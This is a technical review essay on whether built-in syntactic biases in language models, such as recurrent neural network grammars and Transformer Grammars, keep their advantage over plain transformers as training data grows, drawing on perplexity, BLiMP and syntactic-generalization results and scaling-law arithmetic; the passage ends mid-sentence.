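# Do built-in grammar biases keep their advantage as language models train on more data?

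## What a syntactic bias is and how to tell whether its advantage is shrinking

A syntactic bias in a language model is any feature of its design or training that steers it towards rules based on phrases rather than on word order alone. Some researchers train models to produce grammatical trees along with words, some restrict a model's internal connections to follow the phrases of a sentence, and some train a model on artificial languages before training it on English. With little training text, these models often score higher on grammar tests than models that learn from words alone. It is less clear whether the lead lasts when the text grows from millions of words to hundreds of billions, partly because "the lead shrinks" can mean several different things.

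### Language models, transformers and parse trees

A language model assigns probabilities to the strings of a language. Most models process text from left to right as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in a large body of text.

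The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors over a stack of layers. It does this using attention. At each position, the network computes a weight for every earlier position and mixes in their vectors in proportion to the weights. A word can therefore draw on any earlier word, but nothing in the mechanism marks where a phrase begins or ends. Here, a "plain transformer" means one that learns from word tokens only, with no grammatical annotation or constraint.

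Linguists describe a sentence by its nested phrases as well as by its word order. Take *Cats chase mice*. The words *chase mice* act as a unit (to "Who chases mice?" one can answer "Cats do", where *do* stands in for both words), and this unit combines with *cats* to make the sentence. Such a unit is a constituent, and a diagram of constituents inside constituents is a parse tree. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, write the tree for this sentence on one line:

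(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)

S stands for the sentence and VP for the verb phrase. The symbols that open and close a constituent are structural tokens. A fuller tree would also bracket *cats* and *mice* as noun phrases.

The tree matters because many rules of grammar depend on it. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, ask how a model could find the subject of *said* in "Can you repeat what the senator next to the cats said?" Picking the first noun gives *you*, and picking the nearest noun gives *the cats*. Only a rule that treats *the senator next to the cats* as one constituent gives the senator. In shorter sentences all three rules often give the same answer, so a model could learn any of them from the same text.

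Every finite training set is consistent with more than one generalization, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of them over the others. Mueller and Linzen use the term broadly, to cover both the architecture and whatever earlier training has left in the parameters. The broad definition is useful here because one way to supply grammar changes only the starting values of those parameters.

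### How researchers supply grammar

The most direct way is to put the trees into the training text. The model learns to predict the bracketed line above, including its structural tokens, just as it predicts words. A variant leaves the text unchanged and adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the network when its internal vectors predict the tree badly. Nobody has annotated billions of words by hand, so an automatic parser produces the trees for large datasets. These trees, called silver trees, contain errors, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much the errors matter.

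Other researchers constrain the architecture. In the best-known design, Transformer Grammars, a structural mask limits which positions the network can attend to. At the symbol that closes a constituent, the network attends only to the parts of that constituent and combines them into one vector. Later positions can attend to this vector but not to the words inside the constituent. A syntactic language model is one that generates the tree together with the sentence or whose computation follows the tree, and many do both.

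In pre-pretraining, the network trains briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary training begins. These sequences, such as strings of correctly nested brackets, share nesting with human language but none of its words. The method needs no parser, and the model differs from a plain transformer only in the weights it has when ordinary training starts.

### Perplexity, BLiMP and the syntactic generalization suites

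The oldest yardstick is perplexity. For a test text of N words it is

PPL = p(w₁, …, w_N)^(-1/N),

so a model that gave every word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, the average number of units of information by which the text outruns the model's predictions, and a fixed difference in loss corresponds to a fixed ratio of perplexities.

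Syntactic language models assign probabilities to pairs of sentence and tree, so the probability of a sentence alone is the sum over all its possible trees, which are too many to list. Wang and colleagues sum over at most 300 candidate trees per sentence. For a given preceding text, this can only understate the sentence's probability, which puts the syntactic model at a disadvantage in the comparison.

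A more serious limitation is that perplexity averages over every word, and most words don't test a grammatical rule. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of network on the same newspaper text and found no simple relationship between perplexity and grammatical performance once they held the amount of text constant. Conclusions about loss are therefore only a rough guide to scores on grammar tests.

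BLiMP measures grammar more directly, with minimal pairs: two English sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, wrote templates for 67 kinds of contrast across 12 grammatical phenomena and generated 1,000 pairs from each. One pair for subject-verb agreement is

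- These casseroles disgust Kayla.
- These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

Guessing would score 50 percent. A model that works from sequences of only five words scored 61.2 percent. The main version of GPT-2 tested, a plain transformer with 774 million parameters, scored 81.5 percent. The majority vote of 20 crowd workers matched the intended answer on 96.4 percent of the sampled pairs, while individual workers matched it on 88.6 percent.

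*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for often producing sentences with implausible meanings and little variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already answered the objection about meaning, arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammatical contrast. The lack of variety is harder to dismiss, because a model can pass a narrow template by relying on a narrow cue. Warstadt and colleagues' own results on questions such as *Brett knew what many waiters find* hint at this problem. The models mostly succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed and failed when it contained a gap it should not have, which would be unexpected if they had learned a general rule linking question words to gaps.

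Hu and colleagues took a stricter approach. Their 34 test suites compare surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in context, at chosen points in a set of related sentences. One item uses a sentence that misleads human readers, together with three variants of it:

- (A) *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home.*
- (B) has *forgotten* in place of *kicked*.
- (C) keeps *kicked* but puts *who was* in front of it.
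- (D) makes both changes at once.

In (A), a reader takes *kicked* for the main verb and stumbles at *found*. Adding *who was* removes the ambiguity, and so does using *forgotten*, which cannot be a main verb in that position. A model passes the item only if *found* has lower surprisal in both (B) and (C) than in (A), and the difference in surprisal between (C) and (D) is smaller than that between (A) and (B). The syntactic generalization (SG) score is the share of items a model passes, averaged over suites. Guessing gives only about 25 percent because most items require several inequalities to hold at once.

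All four sentences about the child are grammatical, so this item tests whether the model has difficulty where people do. Other suites test grammaticality itself, including agreement, long-distance dependencies and nested clauses. Hu and colleagues counted only 16 of the 47 phenomena in a standard syntax textbook as covered. A syntactically biased model can lead on one benchmark and not the other because they test different things.

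### Two opposite expectations

The expectation that scale will beat built-in structure has a well-known source in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a reinforcement learning researcher. Sutton argues from the history of AI that general methods which exploit more computation win in the end. In chess, programs built on human insight lost to deep search, and the same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton writes that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but "in the long run it plateaus and even inhibits further progress".

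Sutton generalizes from cases, none of which involves a parse tree inside a neural network. One case is slight evidence against his conclusion, since he grants that modern vision networks keep the notion of convolution and certain kinds of invariance, which are inductive biases that people built in by hand. His essay therefore leaves room for some biases to survive scale. He also treats two predictions as one, though they look different on a loss curve. A plateau would mean that the built-in knowledge eventually does harm, while the milder outcome is that it stops mattering.

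Many linguists expected a syntactic bias to keep its advantage however large the training corpus. They reasoned that if statistics over strings cannot capture grammar, more strings should not help a model without syntax trees catch up with one that has them. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) traces this argument to Chomsky's 1957 example *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, a grammatical sentence that simple statistical models of the time could not distinguish from word salad. Futrell and Mahowald are replying to Bolhuis and colleagues, who still defend this view and call language models "useless for linguistics".

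The linguists Futrell and Mahowald reject the inference. They argue that a system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as people who learn language from sound represent more than sound. They seem right that the argument from 1957 does not by itself carry over to transformers. But this shows only that plain models *could* acquire hierarchical structure. We still have to measure how much text they need to do so, compared with a model given a syntactic bias.

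### What "shrinking" can mean on a loss curve

A simple formula helps to separate the possibilities. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) models the final loss of a language model with N parameters and D training tokens as a floor plus two terms, one that falls as a power of N and one that falls as a power of D. Hold N fixed and fold its term into the floor, and what remains is

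L(D) = E + A·D^(-β).

E is the floor, which combines the inherent unpredictability of text with whatever a model of that size cannot capture. A sets the size of the penalty for limited data, and β sets how fast that penalty falls as the training data grows.

The curve is an illustration, not a fit to any syntactic model, and the value β = 0.3 used below is assumed for convenience. The formula calls for caution even with ordinary models, because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions get worse the further one extrapolates in compute. The formula also assumes that each token occurs only once in training, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, but researchers with small corpora commonly train on them many times.

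Suppose first that the bias acts as a constant data multiplier. The biased model with D tokens does as well as a plain one with kD tokens, for the same k at every scale. Subtracting the biased model's loss from the plain model's gives

gap = A·D^(-β) − A·(kD)^(-β) = A·D^(-β)·(1 − k^(-β)).

The second factor is a constant, so the gap falls at the same rate as the data penalty. Going from 40 million tokens (about the size of the largest corpus on which Hu and colleagues trained their own models) to 100 billion (the size of the largest in Wang and colleagues' study) multiplies D by 2,500. Since 2,500^(-0.3) is about 0.096, the gap shrinks to roughly 10 percent of what it was. But k stays the same. With k = 2, the bias is equivalent to 40 million tokens of extra text at the small end and 100 billion at the large end, so the advantage grows when measured in extra text even though it shrinks when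 measured in loss.

Now suppose that the bias is a fixed head start, worth S extra tokens whatever the size of the corpus. This is a natural guess for a short warm-up. The biased model's loss is then E + A·(D + S)^(-β), and when S is small compared with D the gap is approximately

gap ≈ A·β·S·D^(-β-1).

The exponent has grown by one, so the same 2,500-fold increase in data now cuts the gap by a factor of 2,500^1.3, or about 26,000. (With S at 10 million tokens, the approximation is rough at the small end of the data range, and the exact factor is nearer 23,000.) A head start of 10 million tokens is equivalent to multiplying the data by 1.25 at 40 million tokens and by 1.0001 at 100 billion.

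Suppose the gap in loss is 0.1 at 40 million tokens. At 100 billion tokens, a constant multiplier would leave 10 percent of that gap, or 0.01, which a careful experiment could hope to detect. A head start would leave one part in 26,000, or about 0.000004, which nobody could detect. A measurable lead at that scale is therefore evidence against a pure head start. Finding no measurable lead is weaker evidence against a constant multiplier, because noise between training runs could mask the effect of a small one.

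The bias may also cost something. A structural mask that hides the words inside a finished phrase could throw away information that the model needs later, and no amount of text would bring it back. Let the constraint raise the floor by δ while it still multiplies the data by k. Then

gap = A·D^(-β)·(1 − k^(-β)) − δ.

The first term shrinks towards zero and δ does not, so the biased model must eventually fall behind. Setting the gap to zero and solving for D gives the crossing point:

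D* = [A·(1 − k^(-β)) / δ]^(1/β).

The crossing point is very sensitive to δ because the exponent 1/β is more than 3 when β is 0.3. If δ is half as large as the benefit at 40 million tokens (the first term in the gap), the curves cross at about 400 million tokens. If δ is a tenth as large, they cross at about 86 billion. A penalty too small to notice in a small experiment can therefore determine whether the bias still helps when a model trains on much more data.

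| Effect of the bias | Loss gap, plain minus biased | From 40 million to 100 billion tokens | Tokens a plain model needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies data by k | A·D^(-β)·(1 − k^(-β)) | falls to about 10% | kD |
| Adds S tokens | about A·β·S·D^(-β-1) | falls about 26,000-fold | D + S |
| Multiplies data by k, raises the floor by δ | A·D^(-β)·(1 − k^(-β)) − δ | depends on δ; negative beyond D* | less than kD; less than D beyond D* |

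A raised floor can occur in practice. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same kind of curve to diffusion language models, which do not generate text token by token from left to right, and found exponents similar to those of ordinary models but a higher floor.

All three cases assume that the bias does not change β, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites recent studies in which most changes to models and training methods shifted the floor and left the exponent basically unchanged. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of architecture at several sizes and found that they improved at clearly different rates. The standard transformer had the best slope, although others beat it at some sizes. But Tay and colleagues fitted straight lines to performance, and over a limited range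 such a fit cannot distinguish a smaller exponent from a higher floor. They also varied model size while keeping the number of training steps fixed, and none of their architectures used parse trees. The warning against comparing models at only one size also applies to syntactic biases, because the best architecture changed with scale.

### Ceilings and extra computation

Unlike loss, grammar benchmark scores stop at 100 percent, which complicates the comparison. Warstadt and colleagues conjecture that BLiMP accuracy follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of training data. If the bias is equivalent to multiplying the training data by a constant, it shifts that curve sideways by a constant amount, but the biased model's lead in points varies along the curve. For example, suppose the curve is logistic, runs from 50 to 100 percent, and shifts by one unit of log-odds. In the middle, the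 biased model scores 86.6 against 75, a lead of nearly 12 points. Near the top, it scores about 99 against 97.5, a much smaller lead, though it still makes well under half as many errors. Comparing error rates as well as scores removes much of the false impression that the advantage is shrinking.

Scores near the bottom of a learning curve can also be a poor guide to later scores. On island effects, the constraints that rule out questions such as *Which is John fixing bikes?*, Warstadt and colleagues found that Transformer-XL, an early transformer, gained about 0.4 points for each doubling of its training text. From this they estimated that it would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest phenomena. Extending the same slope from the published Transformer-XL's score of 48.4 percent to the roughly 8 billion tokens used to train GPT-2 predicts about 51 percent, but GPT-2 scored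 70.6 percent. The two models differ in more than their training data, so this is not a clean test of the extrapolation, but it gives some reason to doubt that progress follows a straight line.

Current experiments are closer to the ceiling on some benchmarks than on others. After training on about 100 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues' plain transformer with a billion parameters scored 79.7 percent on BLiMP and 88.0 percent on the SG suites. A biased model could still score much higher on BLiMP, so the ceiling doesn't explain a small lead there.

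Structural tokens also give a model more computation. A transformer does a fixed amount of work at each position, so every bracket gives it an extra step to process what came before, whether or not the bracket carries any grammatical information. In Wang and colleagues' data, trees with one closing symbol per constituent make the sequence about 2.4 times as long as the words alone, and trees with two make it about 3.2 times as long. Comparing such a model with a plain transformer on the same words therefore can't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of extra computation. The usual control is a plain transformer that gets meaningless "pause tokens" between the words. At a billion parameters, this control recovers most of what the trees gain on general tasks.

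Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times positions, so a model whose sequences are 2.4 times as long needs about 2.4 times as much compute to train on the same text. The same compute could train a plain transformer of equal size on 2.4 times as many words. Where fresh text is plentiful, a syntactic language model of this kind therefore needs a data multiplier above 2.4 to beat the plain transformer, even without counting the parser's compute. A smaller multiplier can still be useful where text is scarce, as it is for most of the world's languages.

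## Recurrent grammars against plain models on small corpora

The claim that built-in structure improves a model's grammar more than extra training text goes back to a handful of experiments from 2016 to 2020, which used corpora of roughly 1 to 80 million words. The plain model in most of them was an LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before transformers. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step, so it can use information from earlier in the sentence only if that memory still holds it.

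### How a recurrent neural network grammar works

The syntactic rival was the recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, which Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*. It generates a sentence and its parse tree together, using three actions. *Open* starts a constituent with a given label, *generate* adds a word, and *close* completes the constituent that opened last. The results go on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. For *The hungry cat meows*, the sequence runs as follows, with vertical bars between the items on the stack:

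| Step | Action | Stack afterwards | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open S | (S | 1 |
| 2 | open NP | (S \| (NP | 2 |
| 3–5 | generate *The*, *hungry*, *cat* | (S \| (NP \| The \| hungry \| cat | 5 |
| 6 | close | (S \| (NP The hungry cat) | 2 |
| 7 | open VP | (S \| (NP The hungry cat) \| (VP | 3 |
| 8 | generate *meows* | (S \| (NP The hungry cat) \| (VP \| meows | 4 |
| 9 | close | (S \| (NP The hungry cat) \| (VP meows) | 3 |
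| 10 | close | (S (NP The hungry cat) (VP meows)) | 1 |

The important step is step 6, where the close action replaces the three words and the open NP symbol on the stack with a single vector. To compute this vector, two small LSTMs each process the label NP and then the words, one from left to right and the other from right to left, and a further layer merges their final states. The new vector can itself become part of a larger constituent, so the same procedure works at every level of the tree.

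The network computes a probability for each possible next action from the stack, the words so far and the past actions. The probability of a sentence x with tree y is the product over all the actions a₁, …, a_T:

p(x, y) = p(a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁) · … · p(a_T | a₁, …, a_{T−1}).

Dyer and colleagues trained the RNNG on about 950,000 words of the Penn Treebank, a newspaper corpus with hand-made parse trees. It reached a perplexity of 105.2, against 113.4 for an LSTM. The gap was wider in Chinese, at 148.5 against 207.3. These figures are corrected, because the first implementation had a bug that dropped the last part of every constituent, so the vector for *the hungry cat* left out *cat*. Fixing the bug improved parsing in both languages but slightly raised the model's English perplexity, from 102.4 to 105.2.

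### Agreement, polarity items and gaps

A recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) keeps finished phrases on a stack, which should help most when two words that depend on each other have other words between them. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, using subject-verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. The hard cases contain attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number, such as *cabinet* in *the keys to the cabinet are*. In *The flowers in the vase are blooming*, the RNNG has three items on its stack when it reaches *are*, and one of them is the whole subject. A flat sequence of the same words and brackets would have fifteen items.

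With four or five attractors, the RNNG made around 30 percent fewer errors than the best LSTM, but only 720 of the 1.2 million test sentences had that many. With none or one, which covers 99 percent of the test set, it did slightly worse. Kuncoro and colleagues also improved the plain model a great deal without any grammar. Earlier researchers had reported that an LSTM with 50 hidden units had an error rate of about 70 percent with four attractors. Better tuning reduced the error rate to 35 percent for a network of the same size, and a network with 350 units had an error rate of 14 percent.

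Kuncoro and colleagues then tested whether the improvement came from the trees or the composed vectors. They trained an ordinary LSTM on the same trees, written as a flat sequence of words and brackets. On sentences with several attractors, it did no better than an LSTM trained on words alone, so they concluded that the benefit came from composition.

Results were more mixed in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (Wilcox, Qian and colleagues, 2019), which compared an RNNG, a flat tree model and a plain LSTM trained on the same 950,000 words. One test used *ever*, which needs a negative word in the right structural position. *No senator that supported the measure has ever found any support* is fine, but *The senator that supported no measure has ever found any support* is not. The RNNG preferred the correct context in 85 percent of items and the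 flat tree model in 88 percent, both well ahead of the LSTM, so the trees helped even without composition. More text apparently had not helped, since earlier researchers had found that LSTMs trained on far larger corpora treated the two positions alike. For *any*, though, none of the three models beat chance.

Composition did matter for gaps. In *I know what your friend gave to Alex*, the word *what* creates an expectation that the object of *gave* will be missing. Wilcox and colleagues put modifiers of up to 12 words after *friend* and measured how strongly each model still expected the gap. They reported the effect as Cohen's d, its average size divided by its spread across items. For the RNNG, d stayed above 1.3 throughout. For the LSTM it fell from 0.88 without a modifier to 0.37 with a long one, and for the flat tree model from 1.02 to below 0.4.

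The result reversed when the gap lay inside a further clause, as in *I know who the hostess believed your aunt insulted at the party*. With just one such clause, neither tree-trained model showed a significant expectation of a gap. An LSTM trained on about 800 million words showed no significant weakening until the gap was more than three clauses deep. Long-range gaps were rare in the small corpus, where only 19 crossed three clause boundaries, and the trees did not make up for the missing examples. Wilcox and colleagues therefore found that training on a million words with trees worked better than training on a far larger corpus without them for one rule, but worse for another.

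### What more text did for LSTMs

None of these comparisons systematically varied the amount of training text. Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) did so for plain models in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*. They trained 125 LSTMs, using five network sizes, five corpus sizes from 2 to 80 million words, and five different samples of text at each corpus size. They then tested the models on agreement in several constructions.

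Increasing the training data from 2 to 10 million words clearly improved the LSTMs' accuracy. The increase from 20 to 40 million words also made a detectable difference, but those from 10 to 20 million and from 40 to 80 million did not. On some constructions, accuracy barely changed. For reflexives across a relative clause (*The manager that the architects like doubted himself*), it stayed between 61 and 76 percent whatever the size of the network or corpus. GPT and BERT, two early transformers trained on at least a billion words, did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten agreement conditions, although the scoring methods were not identical.

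Van Schijndel and colleagues estimated how much text models would need to match human accuracy by assuming that every later doubling of the training data would cut errors by the same percentage as the doubling from 20 to 40 million words. On that assumption, models would need more than 10 billion words to reach human accuracy on each construction where they still fell short. They concluded that learning syntax from a realistic amount of data probably requires explicit supervision or a stronger inductive bias.

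The estimate is sensitive to the measured rate of improvement because small differences compound with each doubling of the training data. Suppose a model makes errors 30 percent of the time at 40 million words and the target is 10 percent. The model needs about 55 billion words if each doubling removes a tenth of the errors, and about 110 trillion if each removes a twentieth. For agreement across a long coordinated verb phrase, van Schijndel and colleagues projected about 10⁷⁸, 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁶ words from three successive doublings. They chose the most optimistic doubling as a conservative basis for their argument, but with such a spread the data hardly constrain the answer.

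### Twenty combinations of model and corpus

Hu and colleagues trained five kinds of model on four corpora of newspaper text, each contained in the next larger one. The models were an LSTM, an RNNG, a plain transformer with GPT-2's design, a 5-gram model, and an ordered-neurons LSTM, whose architecture favours hierarchical structure but which gets no trees. An automatic parser supplied the RNNG's trees, so even when the models trained on the same number of words, the RNNG also had information the parser had learned from human annotation.

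The perplexities show how differently the models responded to more text:

| Training tokens | Sentences | LSTM | RNNG | GPT-2 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40,000 | 98.2 | 122.5 | 529.9 |
| 4.8 million | 200,000 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 183.1 |
| 14 million | 600,000 | 59.1 | 71.1 | 37.0 |
| 42 million | 1.8 million | 57.1 | 69.6 | 32.1 |

Comparisons down a column are approximate because most models' vocabularies grew with the corpus. The RNNG was worse than the LSTM at every corpus size but scored clearly higher on the 34 syntactic generalization suites. According to Hu and colleagues, one model with tree supervision matched a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as many tokens.

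To separate the two factors, they fitted a mixed-effects regression that predicts the score on each suite from the architecture and the logarithm of the corpus size. Both predictors were significant. They then removed each in turn and compared the fit using AIC, a measure that penalizes extra parameters and on which lower is better. The AIC was −581 without corpus size and −574 without architecture, so architecture explained more of the variation. The pattern held when they left out the five-word model, the transformer or both. Corpus size had a visible effect mainly on agreement, where the models trained on a million tokens did badly.

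The transformers, trained on 14 or 42 million tokens, scored about as well on the suites as the released GPT-2, with less than 1 percent of its training data. Hu and colleagues took this as a sign of diminishing returns to data, but they also identified a serious confound. The transformers used GPT-2's list of word pieces, which OpenAI had derived from GPT-2's much larger corpus. When Hu and colleagues trained the transformers on whole words instead, the SG scores dropped sharply.

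### From 42 million words to billions

Hu and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than the amount of data for learning syntax, but this does not mean that built-in grammar matters more, even within the range of corpus sizes they tested. The plain transformer had the lowest SG scores of any neural model on the two smaller corpora and the highest on the two larger ones. Much of the architecture effect in their regression is therefore a difference between plain designs, and the ranking of designs depended on the amount of training text.

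The match with the released GPT-2 also did not replicate. In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, Qian, Naseem and colleagues (2021) trained the same transformer design on the same newspaper text, using several random starting points. When trained on the largest corpus, the transformer averaged 66.5 percent on the suites, against 80.8 percent for the released model. Both teams used GPT-2's word pieces, so the vocabulary cannot explain why their results differ, and differences in training are a likelier cause. Qian and colleagues also found that scores rose as the training data grew from 14 to 42 million tokens, so more data helped transformers even in that range.

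Hu and colleagues' corpora span a factor of 42, or about 5.4 doublings, and getting from the largest of them to 100 billion tokens takes another 11. Over those 11 doublings, scores rise from Qian and colleagues' 66.5 percent to the 88.0 percent that Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter transformer reached. That is about 2 points per doubling, some of it due to the larger network. At that rate, a model would gain only about 10 points across Hu and colleagues' range, which is easy to overlook beside the differences between architectures, even though the gain over all 16 doublings would be large.

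The same arithmetic weakens the claim of a hundredfold saving in data. When scores rise slowly with data, a plain model needs far more text to close even a modest gap. If it gains 1 point each time its data doubles, it needs 128 times the text to make up 7 points, but if it gains 2 points per doubling, it needs only about 11 times. The hundredfold figure also comes from a comparison with a sequential recurrent network, so it is weak evidence that the tree-trained model has an advantage over a transformer.

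Some evidence points the other way. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) tested versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words, trained on 1 million to 1 billion words. The versions trained on a million words were clearly the worst, but beyond that more text did not reliably raise the SG score. One model trained on 100 million words beat all three trained on a billion, but another trained on 100 million scored 15 points lower. When models trained on the same amount of text vary this much, three per size are too few to detect a gain of a few points per doubling. The test procedure also gave the models each sentence's length in advance, information that left-to-right models don't have.

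A direct test would train the RNNG on billions of words, but none of these researchers trained it on more than 42 million. Its design makes larger runs difficult. Every sentence needs a parse, and the order of stack operations varies between sentences, so it is hard to process many of them in parallel on a graphics processor. Summing over candidate trees also makes scoring slow.

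## Transformer Grammars and their successors on mid-sized corpora

Transformers made it practical to train syntactic language models on tens of millions of words, because a graphics processor can handle all the positions of a training sequence at once. But they lacked the composition step of recurrent grammars, which replaces a finished phrase with a single vector.

Qian and colleagues trained a transformer with GPT-2's design on 42 million tokens of parsed newspaper text, writing each tree as a flat sequence of words and brackets, without composition. Its SG score was 72.3 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the plain transformer. They also trained a version that restricted two attention heads in each layer (a head is one of several parallel attention computations). One head could attend only to the constituent still under construction, and the other only to what was outside it. This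 version scored 74.8 percent, though the restriction brought no consistent benefit across their tests. Training on trees closed about half of the gap to the released GPT-2, and Qian and colleagues left open whether parsing a larger corpus would close the rest.

### How a Transformer Grammar composes phrases

Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, built composition into the attention pattern itself. Their model generates a tree from left to right as a line of opening symbols, words and closing symbols:

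(S (NP the blue bird NP) (VP sings VP) S)

A stack lists the positions that the network can still attend to. Most positions use STACK attention, in which the position joins the stack and attends to everything on it. The position that closes a constituent uses COMPOSE attention. It attends only to the constituent's positions, from the opening symbol to the last part, and then replaces them on the stack. Its vector then represents the whole constituent.

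A closing symbol has two jobs, since the network must summarize the phrase and then use the wider context to predict what comes next. Each position has only one attention pattern, so Sartran and colleagues write every closing symbol twice. The first copy composes and predicts nothing. The second copy attends to the stack and makes the prediction, but never joins the stack itself. The sentence then takes up 14 positions:

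| Position | Symbol | Attention | Earlier positions it attends to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | STACK | none | (S |
| 1 | (S | STACK | 0 | (NP |
| 2 | (NP | STACK | 0, 1 | the |
| 3 | the | STACK | 0–2 | blue |
| 4 | blue | STACK | 0–3 | bird |
| 5 | bird | STACK | 0–4 | NP) |
| 6 | NP) | COMPOSE | 2–5 | none |
| 7 | NP) | STACK | 0, 1, 6 | (VP |
| 8 | (VP | STACK | 0, 1, 6 | sings |
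| 9 | sings | STACK | 0, 1, 6, 8 | VP) |
| 10 | VP) | COMPOSE | 8, 9 | none |
| 11 | VP) | STACK | 0, 1, 6, 10 | S) |
| 12 | S) | COMPOSE | 1, 6, 10 | none |
| 13 | S) | STACK | 0, 12 | none |

Up to position 5, the network works like a plain transformer and can attend to everything so far. Position 6 combines *the blue bird* into one vector, and positions 2 to 5 permanently leave the stack. At position 7, the network predicts a verb phrase because a noun phrase has just ended inside a sentence. At position 9, *sings* can attend to the subject only through the vector at position 6. Positions 10 and 11 repeat steps 6 and 7 for the verb phrase. Position 12 combines the two phrase vectors into one for the sentence. In a longer text, later sentences could attend to this sentence only through that vector.

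Because of this bottleneck, if a later word depends on the subject being singular, the vector at position 6 has to carry that information, whereas a plain transformer could attend directly to *bird*. Sartran and colleagues expected the restriction to push the network towards informative phrase vectors.

Unlike a recurrent grammar, the network can be trained without step-by-step stack operations, because the trees are known and the whole mask can be computed in advance. However, each layer composes only one level of the tree, so information from a word at depth d takes at least d layers to reach the topmost vector. Composition is also less strict than in a recurrent grammar. In the higher layers, the vector for *sings* already contains information from the subject's vector, so information from outside the verb phrase can enter the verb phrase's vector.

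### Higher grammar scores, worse prediction of documents

Sartran and colleagues compared three models with the same number of parameters: a plain Transformer-XL trained on words, the same network trained on flat trees, and a Transformer Grammar. They trained each one from 100 random starting points, on the Penn Treebank (about 1 million words) and on a newspaper corpus of about 40 million words. The mean scores were:

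| Test | Plain | Flat trees | Transformer Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on sentences, 1 million words | 62.6 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Perplexity on sentences, 40 million words | 31.2 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Perplexity on documents, 40 million words | 23.1 | 22.1 | 26.3 |
| SG score, 40 million words | 69.5 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

The Transformer Grammar scores 13 points higher than the plain model on the SG suites, but a flat model, which uses flat trees without composition, already gains 10.7 of those points. Composition adds the other 2.3, mainly on licensing, which covers words such as *ever*. With 100 runs per model, this average difference is reliable. But scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so if they are roughly normal, comparing one run of each model would put the flat model ahead about 15 percent of the time. Most later experiments in this line train each model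 only once or a few times.

Sartran and colleagues also tested much larger plain models. The released GPT-2 scored 78.4, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) scored 79.5, and DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion) scored 79.7. The Transformer Grammar beat all three, though it had only 252 million parameters and was trained on far less text. Sartran and colleagues concluded that scale alone does not make up for missing structure.

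Later results make this hard to accept. Wang and colleagues' plain transformer reached 88.0 with a billion parameters, a seventieth as many as Chinchilla. It is unlikely to have learned more English grammar than Chinchilla, so differences in testing probably explain much of the gap. For instance, Sartran and colleagues averaged over 31 of the 34 suites. Scores from different papers can evidently differ by several points for reasons unrelated to grammar, and the Transformer Grammar's lead over Chinchilla is only 2.8 points. The Transformer Grammar also had help at test time from a separate parser, which proposed candidate trees. Sartran and colleagues themselves suggest that a preference for valid parses makes the suites easier.

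On whole documents, the Transformer Grammar's perplexity is 14 percent higher than the plain model's and 19 percent higher than the flat-tree model's. To find which words accounted for the higher perplexity, Sartran and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that the Transformer Grammars and the flat-tree models gave each word of held-out documents. The Transformer Grammars' log-probability was lower by an average of 0.05 for common words and 0.55 for words that make up less than one in 100,000 tokens. With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.55 means that the Transformer Grammars gave these rare words about 58 percent of the probability that the flat-tree models did.

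The mask also interferes with copying. When a word had appeared in an earlier sentence but not yet in the current one, the difference was −0.29, compared with −0.13 for words new to the context. A plain transformer can attend to a name from two sentences ago and repeat it, but a Transformer Grammar has only one vector for that whole sentence, which may not preserve the name. These are only tendencies, since word frequency explained about 4 percent of the variation in the differences and repetition about 1 percent.

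### Why the perplexities are upper bounds

Like Wang and colleagues, Sartran and colleagues could sum over only 300 candidate trees per sentence, a set Y′ that a parser proposed. The sum can therefore only understate the probability of a sentence x:

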